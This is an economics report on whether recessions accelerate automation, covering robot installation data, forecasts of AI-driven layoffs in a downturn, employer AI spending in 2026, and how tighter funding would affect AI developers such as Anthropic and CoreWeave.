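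In the United States, industries that rely more on routine tasks fell further behind in recoveries after 1985. In the first year of recovery, the gap in employment growth between an average industry and one that was one standard deviation more routine widened by 2.0 percentage points. Across all 17 countries, the change was 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Recoveries outside the United States also did not become clearly more jobless. GDP grew about 1.1 points more slowly in the first year of recovery after 1985 than before, but hours worked grew only 0.3 points more slowly, which could have been chance. The difference between the United States and the other countries therefore doesn't depend on the choice of method.

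The American result has weaknesses too. Output may also have recovered more slowly in routine-intensive US industries after 1985, by an estimated 3.2 points in the first year, though the margin of error is wide. If that estimate is right, weak sales could explain much of the slow hiring. Graetz and Michaels found no evidence that workers with a middle level of education, who do much of the routine work, fared especially badly in these industries during recent US recessions.

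Graetz and Michaels's results for other countries don't show that European employers stopped automating in recessions, because a firm can automate its clerks' work and hire salespeople, and total employment will recover normally. When they measured technology by each industry's use of information and communications equipment instead of its routine work, they found some sign across the 17 countries that jobs grew more slowly in heavier-using industries in the first year of recent recoveries, but not by the second year. When they used exposure to industrial robots, the pattern had if anything weakened since 1985.

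### Robots in the Great Recession

Robots are easier to count than software, and the counts measure purchases directly. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, publishes the number of industrial robots installed each year in its *World Robotics* reports. The figures here are rounded, and the federation revises them slightly between editions.

| Year | Industrial robots installed worldwide |
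|---|---|
| 2007 | 114,000 |
| 2008 | 113,000 |
| 2009 | 60,000 |
| 2010 | 120,000 |
| 2019 | 382,000 |
| 2020 | 384,000 |
| 2021 | 517,000 |

Industrial robot installations fell by almost half in 2009. Carmakers and electronics manufacturers buy a large share of these robots, often to equip new production lines, and few of them were building new lines that year. Factories around the world were partly idle, so installing robots would have disrupted production less than usual, but the fall in installations suggests that this was not the main influence on buyers.

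Robot installations doubled in 2010 and reached a record of about 166,000 in 2011, as one would expect if manufacturers had postponed projects rather than abandoned them. The recession still delayed automation. If installations had stayed at their 2008 level in 2009, factories would have received about 53,000 robots a year or two sooner than they did.

Layoffs can be a misleading measure of adoption. Routine jobs in the United States fell steeply in the Great Recession, but so did purchases of robots, the machines people most readily associate with the loss of those jobs. Some factory workers who lost their jobs in 2009 may have lost them to robots, but in many cases their employers would have bought those robots before the recession.

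### The 2020 recession

In 2020, employers had another reason to automate because workers could infect each other and their customers with COVID-19. A touchscreen that took orders in a restaurant reduced that risk even if it saved no wages. Employers don't have this reason in an ordinary recession, so an increase in automation in 2020 would be weak evidence that recessions in general increase automation.

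Early research on the pandemic concentrated on which workers were exposed to automation. In *COVID-19 and Implications for Automation*, Chernoff and Warman (2020) found that US women with low to middling wages and education were especially likely to hold jobs that were both easy to automate and risky for infection. In *Forced Automation by COVID-19?*, Ding and Saenz Molina (2020) used the monthly US household survey and found that occupations that were easier to automate lost more jobs in the first months of the pandemic.

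The job losses of 2020 are even harder to interpret than those of earlier recessions. Cashiers' jobs can be automated, but many cashiers stopped work that April because the government had closed their shops. If employers had then automated many of those jobs, one would expect another jobless recovery. Instead, total US employment regained its pre-recession level in about two and a half years, compared with more than six after the Great Recession. Some employers surely did automate, but not enough to hold back total employment.

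Surveys suggest a burst of technology adoption during the Covid-19 recession. In July 2020 the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 800 senior executives around the world, and two-thirds said they were increasing investment in automation and AI (*The future of work after COVID-19*, 2021). *The business response to Covid-19* (Riom and Valero, 2020) found that more than 60% of the British firms surveyed had adopted new technologies or management practices between late March and late July 2020. But much of what firms adopted in those months helped people work from home or sell online rather than replacing them. The McKinsey figure measures automation more directly, but it relies on what executives said about their spending at a time when companies wanted to appear modern.

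Robot installations did not surge in 2020. The worldwide total was almost the same as in 2019, which had itself been a weak year after a record of about 422,000 in 2018. Installations rose by about 20% in China, where factories reopened early, but fell by about 8% in the United States and 23% in Japan. Demand for factory goods explains this pattern better than fear of infection does. If fear had been the main influence, the United States, where the virus was still spreading fast, should have bought more robots and China fewer.

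Installations then jumped by about a third in 2021. Demand for goods recovered strongly that year, workers were scarce, and some manufacturers were probably also carrying out postponed projects. Infection risk may have contributed as well. In *Pandemics and Automation*, Sedik and Yoo (2021) found that robot adoption rose after earlier pandemics, particularly when many people fell ill and the economy suffered badly. But those outbreaks were much smaller than COVID-19, and the 2021 counts can't be used to separate the effect of infection fears from that of strong demand.

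### Which technology, and where

The evidence that recessions speed up automation is strongest for computers and software in American firms that could afford them. Zhang's study and one by Hershbein and Kahn reached similar conclusions from different data, and both found that investment accompanied the change in staffing. More of the adoption took place where there was more routine work to replace or where the slump was deeper, which can be true even if total spending on technology doesn't rise in a recession.

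The evidence on industrial robots suggests that recessions delay automation. Robot purchases collapsed in the Great Recession and fell in the United States and Japan in 2020. This fits the earlier argument about weak demand. Manufacturers often buy robots to expand, whereas accounting software can take over existing office work. The comparison is rough, since we can't tell from a worldwide count of robots whether a few hard-pressed manufacturers bought more while the rest bought fewer.

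In Western Europe, the recession seems to have held back investment in the industries it hit hardest, and probably automation too, though any delay in information technology was short. Europe's routine jobs declined anyway. Graetz and Michaels note that the long-run shift between occupations has been very similar in the United States and other developed countries, even though routine job losses were concentrated in recessions only in the United States.

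Recessions may therefore have changed the timing of automation more than the amount. In the model of a technological transition described earlier, the share of Americans in routine jobs would have fallen by 2012 to the level observed after the Great Recession, even without the recession. On that estimate, the recession, one of the deepest since the 1930s, brought the decline forward by a few years at most.

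## Would employers adopt AI faster in the next recession?

The United States has not had a recession since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so nobody has seen how employers use generative AI during one. Forecasters must rely on earlier waves of automation, which mostly replaced routine work, and on what employers have done with AI while the economy was growing. According to the best-known forecasts, a recession would set off a sudden wave of replacement, this time among skilled office workers.

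### Two predictions

Gita Gopinath, then first deputy managing director of the International Monetary Fund, argued in the speech *Crisis Amplifier?* (IMF, 2024) that when profits are good, firms can afford to invest in automation and also keep workers who now add less value. In a downturn they dismiss those workers to cut costs, so the full effect of automation becomes visible only then or shortly afterwards. Gopinath said 30% of jobs in advanced economies were at risk of replacement by AI, including skilled work that earlier automation had not affected. She described this as a risk, not a prediction, but warned that the absence of mass replacement in good times does not rule out an "abrupt shift" in a recession (Confino, 2024, *Recession could create an 'abrupt shift' in AI adoption*).

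Murat Tasci, a senior US economist at JPMorgan, made a similar forecast in August 2025. According to Fortune, he expects AI to displace many people in "non-routine cognitive" occupations, such as engineering, design and law. These occupations account for nearly 45% of US employment and were little affected by past recessions. Axios' *The next jobs downturn could mean an AI-induced purge of millions* quotes the reasoning, which is the opportunity-cost argument from research on earlier automation.

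Gopinath and Tasci agree about layoffs but differ somewhat on adoption. In Gopinath's account, firms buy much of the technology during the boom, and the recession mainly affects when they dismiss people, though she expects some firms to finish automating a task instead of rehiring for it. In Tasci's account, the recession itself makes adoption cheaper. If Gopinath is right, the next recession could bring heavy job losses from AI without employers adopting it any faster than before.

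Gopinath supported the argument by saying that nearly 90% of US job losses related to automation since the mid-1980s happened in the first year of recessions. She attributed this figure to the research on routine jobs described earlier. But the working-paper version, Jaimovich and Siu's *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2012, revised 2018), reports that 88% of the fall in routine employment per head of population since 1990 occurred around recessions. Jaimovich and Siu did not measure automation, and their data can't separate it from offshoring.

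The period is also longer than a year, because Jaimovich and Siu counted from six months before each recession began to six months after it ended. For the Great Recession, that comes to two and a half years. The three periods together cover about a fifth of the time between 1990 and 2017, so it is still remarkable that they contain 88% of the decline. Gopinath's speech also extends the pattern of jobless recoveries to Western Europe, where the evidence for it is much weaker.

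Tasci has newer evidence that, for the first time, people who last worked in non-routine cognitive jobs make up a larger share of the unemployed than people from non-routine manual jobs, such as food preparation. Tasci calls this ominous, but it partly reflects the growth of non-routine cognitive jobs from 30% of employment in the early 1980s to nearly 45%. If an occupation's unemployment rate stays at 2% while its workforce grows by half, the number of unemployed people from it also grows by half, even though workers' risk of unemployment hasn't increased.

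David Sacks, a technology investor who was also the White House's adviser on AI, considers predictions of mass job loss overhyped because people still have to give an AI model the context it needs, write detailed prompts and check the results. The need for this work limits how many jobs a firm can cut but doesn't protect all of them. If one lawyer can check the drafts that two used to write, the firm needs fewer lawyers for the same amount of work.

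### Easy to start and easy to cancel

Factories pay for robots upfront, but employers can pay for AI by the month or by the amount of text a model reads and writes. Tight credit and uncertainty about sales should therefore hold back AI adoption less than they held back robot adoption.

But Tasci's argument applies to deeper changes than starting to use tools this easy. In these changes, a firm connects AI to its records, rewrites its procedures and retrains its staff. Small US businesses already find this expensive. In Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms (2026), *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses*, firms interested in AI said the obstacles included the price of suitable tools, the time needed for training and the need to upgrade their systems.

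Employers can also cut AI spending quickly, as several large ones did in 2026. A Bain consultant told the Associated Press that token costs at the large businesses her firm advises were doubling almost every other month. A company that pays $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers already spends $4 million a month (ABC News, *AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending*, 2026). Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months, mostly on a coding tool, and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month (Landymore, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, 2026). Meta and AT&T also set limits, and Amazon abolished a leaderboard that ranked employees by AI use (Constantin, *Tokenminimizing*, 2026).

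These limits followed a period of heavy spending, so they don't mean that employers were giving up on AI. At the end of May, Semafor's *Companies evaluate aggressive AI spending as costs pile up* (2026) found few signs of a general retreat and mentioned a law firm that had set aside $500 million for its own AI platform. But employers imposed the limits in a growing economy. In a recession, finance directors would look harder for costs to cut, and they can cancel an AI subscription faster than they can dismiss staff.

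An invented example shows how an employer might choose between the two. An office has ten workers, who each cost $6,000 a month. An AI tool costs $1,000 a month per worker and raises the number of cases each worker can handle a month from 80 to 100. In good times, 1,000 cases come in every month, and the tool is worth buying because the office would otherwise need to hire. Then a recession cuts the monthly caseload to 800.

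| Choice in the recession | Monthly cost | Cost of dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the AI and all ten workers | $70,000 | none |
| Cancel the AI and keep all ten workers | $60,000 | none |
| Keep the AI and dismiss two workers | $56,000 | $24,000 |

Ten workers can handle 800 cases without the AI, so the firm no longer needs the time it saves. Cancelling the AI saves $10,000 a month immediately. Keeping it and dismissing two workers saves $14,000 a month, but the extra $4,000 takes six months to cover the cost of the dismissals. An employer who expects orders to return within six months therefore saves more by cancelling the AI, and one who expects a longer slump saves more by cutting staff. Where dismissals cost twice as much, the firm needs a year to recover the cost, which is one reason to expect AI to replace fewer workers in much of Europe.

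The price of AI matters as much as the length of the slump. At $1,500 per worker, which is Uber's limit, keeping the AI and eight workers costs $60,000 a month, the same as cancelling the AI, so the firm would never recover the cost of the dismissals. At $500, it would recover that cost in three months. Some employers are already moving to cheaper models. A consultant in The Straits Times' *After the AI binge, companies balk at soaring bills* (2026) puts the price of a million tokens at $15 for a large model and about five cents for a small one. If small models can do the work, employers could use more AI in a recession while spending less on it, which would hurt the companies that sell the most expensive models.

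The price of the tool isn't the full cost, because somebody has to check what it produces. *Corporate America Is Starting to Ration AI as Cost Skyrockets*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, cites software engineers and startup executives who say that companies still spend heavily on reviewing, debugging and rewriting AI-written code. According to EntelligenceAI, a startup that collected data from more than 2,000 companies, only 18% of what they spend on tokens for coding leads to software that reaches users. In the example, if checking reduced each worker's output from 100 cases to 90, the firm could dismiss only one person, and keeping the AI would cost $63,000 a month, which is more than cancelling it would cost.

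### How deeply employers use AI now

The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. About 18% did between November 2025 and January 2026, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues. The figure was just over 21% by the second quarter of 2026, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper reported by TechInformed. Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable because the question then covered only AI used in producing goods or services, and it now covers any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

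Other surveys give much higher numbers. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that around 70% of firms use AI. Part of the gap comes from firm size. Most American businesses are tiny, and the Census figure for late 2025 rises from 18% to 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Definitions matter too. The European Central Bank's survey of euro area firms also finds about 70%, but that includes firms that are only experimenting. Just 7% describe their use as significant, according to Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*.

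A recession could therefore change how deeply firms use AI much more than how many use it. Most large employers have already taken the easy step of adopting AI, but the more disruptive step of using it deeply, which a slump makes cheaper, is still ahead of them. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's own records, reports that the amount of text ChatGPT produced for corporate customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and that about half of that growth came from organisations that had signed up before the period began. A survey that counts only how many firms use AI would miss the growth from these existing customers.

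In the Census survey, firms also report whether they expect to be using AI in six months. If a recession begins, economists could compare actual use with what firms had expected before it, which would give a rough measure of the recession's effect on the number of firms using AI. In 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, and it grew by only 14%, but by late 2025 their forecasts were close to what happened.

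There is little evidence that AI pays off, so AI spending is vulnerable when money is short. More than 80% of the firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported no impact from AI over the previous three years. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, in which 40% put their cost savings from AI below 10%. However, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) found in *AI adoption, productivity and employment* that AI raised labour productivity in European firms by 4% without reducing employment. The gains were mostly in medium and large firms and depended on spending on software, data and training as well.

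Deep adoption may also reduce profits before it increases them. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports this "J-curve" in profitability among large US companies that had built AI into their business processes. A firm that begins deep adoption in a recession needs enough cash to last until its profitability improves.

### Cash, credit and scarce workers

Research on which firms adopt AI gives some support to the idea that a recession would slow adoption. Chatterji and colleagues, who are all OpenAI employees or paid contractors, matched OpenAI's corporate customers to the financial accounts of US public companies. The median customer had revenue of about $2.3 billion in 2024, compared with $210 million for the median non-customer. Companies with more revenue per worker were also more likely to be customers, even after the researchers controlled for size and industry.

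Chatterji and colleagues warn against reading this association as cause and effect. A fall in profits would slow adoption if companies buy AI because they have money to spare, but a bad year might make no difference if well-run companies simply tend to be both more profitable and quicker to try new tools. The association is also small. Companies with twice the revenue per worker were 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points more likely to be customers, in a sample where only a few per cent of companies were.

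How firms pay for AI is a better reason to expect a slowdown. Ferrando and colleagues found that euro area firms mostly use their own funds, and rely less on grants, subsidised loans and ordinary bank loans. Falling sales directly reduce firms' own funds. Borrowing may not fill the gap, because AI projects combine hardware with intangible spending, a difficulty that Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) mentions. If a borrower defaults, the bank can seize servers but can't recover money spent on training staff.

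Banks might push some borrowers to adopt AI in a recession. In the Federal Reserve's January 2026 survey of loan officers, some banks were more willing to lend to firms that benefit from AI, and a majority were less willing to lend to firms that AI threatens, according to GlobeSt's *AI exposure emerges as factor in bank lending decisions* (2026). If banks did the same when credit was tight, a firm might adopt AI partly to keep its credit line. This is speculative, because the banks answered during a period of growth and may have been judging a borrower's industry more than its own use of AI.

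*Local Heterogeneity in Artificial Intelligence Jobs over Time and Space* (Andreadis, Kalotychou and colleagues, 2025) used job advertisements from US counties between 2014 and 2023 and found more AI adoption where workers were scarce. A recession makes workers easier to find, so on this evidence it would remove one motive for adopting AI. But the study counts advertisements for AI-related jobs, which firms are more likely to place when they are hiring anyway, and most of its data come from before ChatGPT. No published study appears to have tested directly whether higher interest rates or falling sales speed up or slow down firms' use of generative AI.

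### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Some employers say they are already replacing people with AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers attributed 7% of cuts to AI in January 2026 and nearly 40% in May, according to Outlook Business' *AI Overtakes All Other Reasons For US Job Cuts As Layoffs Surge* (2026). For the first half of the year, the share was about 23%, or 101,743 jobs, according to Financial Express' *US job cuts plunge 40%* (2026). Those cuts amount to fewer than one in a thousand American jobs.

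The timing doesn't fit the predictions very well. The share peaked in May, when US employers added 172,000 jobs. By October, market and economic conditions had overtaken AI as the main reason for the year's cuts, according to The Business Times' *US firms announce fewest October job cuts in three years* (2026). In November, employers announced 75,321 cuts and attributed a third of them to economic conditions and 28% to AI, as Folha de Pernambuco's *Nos EUA, cortes de vagas saltam 71% e atingem maior nível* (2026) reported. The companies that cited AI that month included insurers and consumer goods makers as well as technology firms. But a firm that uses AI to get through a drop in sales could truthfully give either reason, so the two categories can't separate the effects of AI from those of a weak economy.

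Announcements can also describe plans that are years away. For example, Procter & Gamble intends to cut its manufacturing and supply-chain workforce by 20% to 30% by the end of the decade, according to a Greek report on the November figures, newmoney's *ΗΠΑ* (2026).

Several researchers suspect that companies name AI to make ordinary cuts sound better. Fabian Stephany doubts that layoffs attributed to AI reflect real gains in efficiency and thinks companies are using AI as an excuse. Executives have a motive to do this, since talk of AI may impress investors who would worry if they heard that orders were down. Shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose by about 600% after it announced a move into AI, according to CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026). A recession would strengthen this motive because companies would have more bad news to explain.

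AI can also be a real cause of a layoff without replacing the worker, if the company cuts the job to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that compiles the figures, points out that some companies are spending the money for a job on AI whether or not AI can do that job. If it can't, the company loses the worker's output, which it might accept for a while when orders are weak.

Economists test whether AI is reducing the demand for workers by comparing employers or occupations that differ in their use of it. If employers are replacing people with AI, job postings should fall further where AI use is high. Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, found no such pattern among US firms or industries, although they looked at total postings and could have missed losses in particular occupations. Audoly, Guerin and Topa (2026), in *Do Job Postings Show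 Early Labor Market Effects of AI?*, compared occupations and found little sign that postings for AI-exposed ones had fallen more since ChatGPT's release. But Dodini and Smith, in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, interpret millions of online postings as evidence that AI is already changing the demand for labour in Texas.

Survey evidence from firms is mixed. In the Census supplement, 66% of firms that use AI said it helps workers with their tasks, and only 2% reported cutting jobs because of it, according to Bonney and colleagues. But firms that used AI in more business functions, or invested more in running it, were more likely to have seen employment fall. One possible explanation is that extensive AI use does replace workers but few firms have reached that stage. Another is that firms in trouble turn to AI while they are shrinking for other reasons.

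These studies make it unlikely that AI explains as many layoffs in 2026 as employers claim. They are much weaker evidence about the next recession. Gopinath argues that firms keep surplus workers while times are good, so a lack of job losses during an expansion is consistent both with her argument and with AI replacing few people. Economists could test between these explanations without waiting for a recession by looking at firms whose sales are already falling. If Gopinath is right, firms that use AI heavily should cut more office jobs than those that don't, for the same loss of sales, and should rehire fewer people afterwards. Nobody appears to have published that comparison.

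### Employers' own tests

Employers usually try AI on a small part of their work before relying on it, and these trials can catch problems that the developer missed. There seems to be no published evidence on whether employers shorten their trials, or check AI's output less, when they adopt it to cut costs. The reports of companies resisting the cost of AI in 2026 are about spending limits and cheaper models.

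A recession could lead employers to check AI less carefully or more carefully. Checking takes staff time, so an employer short of money may be tempted to skimp on it, and the people it dismisses may be the ones who would have noticed the mistakes. But a slump also leaves the remaining staff with more time to run a careful trial. Current data would be of little help here even if someone had collected them, because most firms aren't adopting AI to save on wages. *Adopting and investing in AI* (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the European Central Bank's survey, far fewer firms gave lower personnel costs as a reason than gave better business processes.

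A recession can also make earlier tests out of date. Gopinath warned in her speech that AI models perform poorly in situations unlike their training data, and that firms relying on them to plan production could make a series of bad forecasts in a slump. She recommended testing such models against unprecedented events. For example, a retailer that tested an AI stock-ordering tool in a year of rising sales would know little about how it behaves when sales fall, and would have to test it again with whatever staff it had left.

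## What does a loss of funding do to the companies that build AI?

Employers who cancel AI subscriptions cut developers' revenue, but developers also depend on investors and lenders. They have to order computing capacity long before they know how much of it customers will pay for. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. By November it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure, with payments running as late as 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). To meet commitments on that scale, a developer has to grow very fast or keep raising money.

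### How quickly a funding downturn affects new models

When its valuation falls, a developer has to sell more of the company to raise the same amount of cash. Raising $60 billion means selling about 3% of a company worth $2 trillion, or 6% of one worth $1 trillion. The existing owners end up with a smaller share, but the developer can still buy as many chips as before.

In Anthropic's stock market listing, for example, a weaker market roughly halved the valuation without making much difference to the money available for computing. Investors had discussed a valuation of about $2 trillion earlier in the autumn, but the price range that Anthropic set on 10 November implied about $1 trillion at most, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range*. The offering and a $26 billion private sale of shares to business partners could still raise up to $90.4 billion in total.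 A month earlier, investors had told the Financial Times that the company hoped to raise $80 billion to $100 billion.

When investors become nervous about a company, they sell its bonds. The price falls, so the yield (the annual return to someone who buys at the new price and gets repaid in full) rises. The company still pays the interest it originally agreed on those bonds, and faces the higher rate only when it takes out new loans or replaces old ones. A jump in yields can therefore stop a new project within weeks but take years to affect all of a company's existing debt.

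Data centres respond even more slowly. They take a year or more to build, and Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reported that in October, Anthropic expected all the capacity it had ordered from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, at about $3.1 billion a month, to be available by December 2026. Nervous investors in November could do little about chips that were already arriving, but they could prevent builders from starting the next data centres, which would leave developers short of capacity in about 2028.

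Training is easier to cut because a developer can postpone a large training run, which occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months, or make it smaller. Anthropic manages its computing as a single pool. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, at least 66% of that pool went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27% to serving customers. A developer that needed revenue could move chips from training to serving customers.

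But cutting training may not save much cash. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), Reuters in September put Anthropic's planned infrastructure spending at $518 billion or more over a decade, about 80% of which it could not cancel or would have to pay even if it left the chips idle. Short-term contracts are easier to give up. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic as saying these cost it $5.0 billion in the third quarter, which is about half of its computing bill for the period. They also cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts, so a developer short of money would probably drop them first.

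The timings below are rough, and the later ones are inferences from how long contracts and construction last.

| What changes | How soon after investors pull back |
|---|---|
| Share prices and bond yields | Days |
| New share sales and loans | Weeks to months |
| Short-term computing contracts and training plans | Weeks to months |
| Supply of new data centres | One to three years |
| Interest on existing fixed-rate debt | When the debt falls due, often years later |

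A developer that runs out of cash may start producing fewer new models within months, while one that can still pay its bills but can't add as much capacity for the future may not slow down for a year or more.

### Research spending when credit is tight

The opportunity-cost argument applies to research as well as automation, so in theory firms should do more research in a slump. Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment*, using data on about 13,000 French firms from 1993 to 2004. They treated a firm as credit-constrained if it had failed to pay its suppliers, since banks could see that record and would be less willing to lend.

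Firms without credit problems devoted a larger share of their investment to research in bad years, as the theory predicts. In firms with credit problems, the share tended to fall in bad years and did not rise as much in good ones, so these firms could fall further behind with each slump. This pattern appeared only in industries that rely heavily on outside finance or have few physical assets to offer as security.

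AI developers rely heavily on outside finance, so the French results suggest that developers short of money would cut research in a funding downturn and rich ones would maintain it. But Aghion and colleagues measured research as a share of investment. A firm that cuts research by 10% and equipment by 30% raises that share while doing less research. French firms also spent their research budgets largely on staff, whereas an AI developer spends much of its budget on computing. If it must pay for chips whether or not it uses them, it has a reason to keep training models until it can no longer pay. AI research might then continue longer than research in other industries but stop more suddenly.

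Credit shortages can also change who does the research. *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2023) compares US patenting around the Great Depression, when thousands of banks failed, in places that the crisis hit hard and places that it hit less hard. Independent inventors in the hard-hit places filed far fewer patents, and their patenting stayed low for years, mostly because they had lost access to finance. The drop was largest among inexperienced inventors and lower-quality patents. Large firms, by contrast, produced more innovations than before.

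A similar shift in AI would leave fewer independent developers, but it might not reduce the number of frontier models by much, because the richest companies already make most of them. The comparison with the 1930s is loose because those inventors depended on local money, while an AI startup can look for investors anywhere in the world.

### The dot-com bust

The closest precedent for a collapse in AI construction is the dot-com bust. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre for internet traffic that mostly came years later than they had expected. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index peaked in March 2000 and had fallen 78% by October 2002. Most of the new fibre lay unused, and two of the biggest network owners, Global Crossing and WorldCom, filed for bankruptcy in 2002.

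Research spending fell later than share prices did. According to the National Science Foundation, US companies spent nearly 4% less on research in 2002 than in 2001, the largest one-year fall since its survey began in 1953. Share prices had peaked almost two years earlier.

When the networks' owners failed, creditors and buyers took the networks over, the price of sending data collapsed, and later internet companies grew by using the cheap capacity. If cloud companies failed in an AI bust, their chips would likewise pass to lenders or new owners, who would want to rent them out quickly. A developer with plenty of cash could then afford more training than before, so a funding downturn might eventually lead the richest developers to produce more new models.

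This bargain wouldn't last as long as it did for fibre, which is useful for decades. AI chips fall behind newer ones within a few years, although the buildings and their power connections keep their value longer. There was also no sign of a glut when Anthropic filed its prospectus, which described the company as short of computing and unable to meet customer demand. Capacity would become cheap only if that demand fell sharply or new data centres added capacity faster than demand grew.

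### The sell-off of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq-100, which tracks the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, reached its record close on 6 October 2026. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Nasdaq was in a correction, a fall of at least 10%, by early November, after voters in the US midterm elections backed limits on data centres.

Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its announced range, and they started trading on 19 November. The shares opened 34% higher and fell roughly 10% the next day, according to Global Market News' *Nasdaq Erases 2026 Gains. Anthropic Plunges 10%. Is the AI Trade Over?* (2026). Companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in value that week, and the index gave up all its gains for the year, according to Mint (2026).

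On 25 November the Nasdaq-100 briefly fell 20% below its record, the usual threshold for a bear market. Anthropic's shares fell as low as $73.85 but recovered in the afternoon to close at $82.19, CNA reported. The Nasdaq-100 closed about 17% below its peak, according to The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026).

Shares then recovered quickly. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) reported that Anthropic closed at $110.76 on 1 December, a third above its listing price, but that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, was still about 34% below its October record. The technology rally stalled the next day, according to trend's *US-Börsen schließen uneinheitlich* (2026).

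Reports about OpenAI were also mixed that week. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026) cited a report that the company aimed to triple its revenue to more than $100 billion in 2027. Two days later, on 3 December, South Korean shares fell about 5% after reports that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets, according to aktiencheck's *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031* (2026).

Analysts gave several reasons for the sell-off. One in The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026) thought higher interest rates were undermining confidence in how AI companies finance their expansion. Others pointed to a leadership crisis at Nvidia, the election results and circular financing, in which suppliers invest in customers who use the money to buy the suppliers' products. Nvidia, for example, is a large investor in the cloud company CoreWeave, and several of Anthropic's suppliers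 joined its private share sale. A supplier whose own shares have fallen may have less to invest in its customers, so both can lose funding at the same time.

This mixture of causes makes autumn 2026 a poor natural experiment. The elections raised the chance of stricter regulation, which could lengthen testing even at well-funded developers. If developers take longer to release models in 2027, the sell-off won't be the only possible reason.

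Credit recovered less than shares did. CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents them to developers, sold bonds in June at a yield of 9.675%. The yield had risen to about 15% by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026), and to almost 18% on 25 November. On 1 December, after shares had been rising for days, it was still 16.17%. Amazon and Nvidia bonds due in the same year yielded about 5.5%.

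Lenders had not turned against AI as a whole. aktiencheck's *CoreWeave Anleihen* (2026) summarises a Reuters analysis of 110 bonds. Over three months, the extra yield that investors demanded above safe bonds appears to have grown by only 0.15 percentage points for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but by 1.18 points for data-centre projects, 1.78 for Oracle and 5.57 for CoreWeave. (The article presents these as the full premiums, but CoreWeave's 2031 bond alone paid more than 11 points above US government debt, so they must be increases.)

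### A developer with cash and a cloud company with debt

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ because they cover different things. Reuters' figure of $518 billion came from an earlier, confidential prospectus. The New York Times later added up individual agreements and reached $807 billion, some of it conditional, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus published on 26 October, left the table of contractual obligations blank. The company gave a total of $895.4 billion on 2 November and raised it to $900.9 billion on 10 November. The 2 November total leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic might pay under agreements without fixed amounts, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

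Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to prospectus figures reported in The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). Only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had more, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had most of it. The company expected to raise another $84.6 billion from the listing and private sale at the middle of its price range, and the final price was higher.

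CoreWeave has large orders but depends on lenders to fulfil them. Its figures here come from the Israeli newspaper Globes (2026).

| | Anthropic | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0bn | $3.66bn |
| Operating profit or loss | −$0.57bn | +$0.21bn |
| Money available | $131.7bn in June, plus about $85bn expected from the listing | $5.7bn of unused credit in September, besides its cash |
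| Large payments ahead | $70.7bn for computing and infrastructure by September 2027 | Nearly $11bn of debt due in 2027 |

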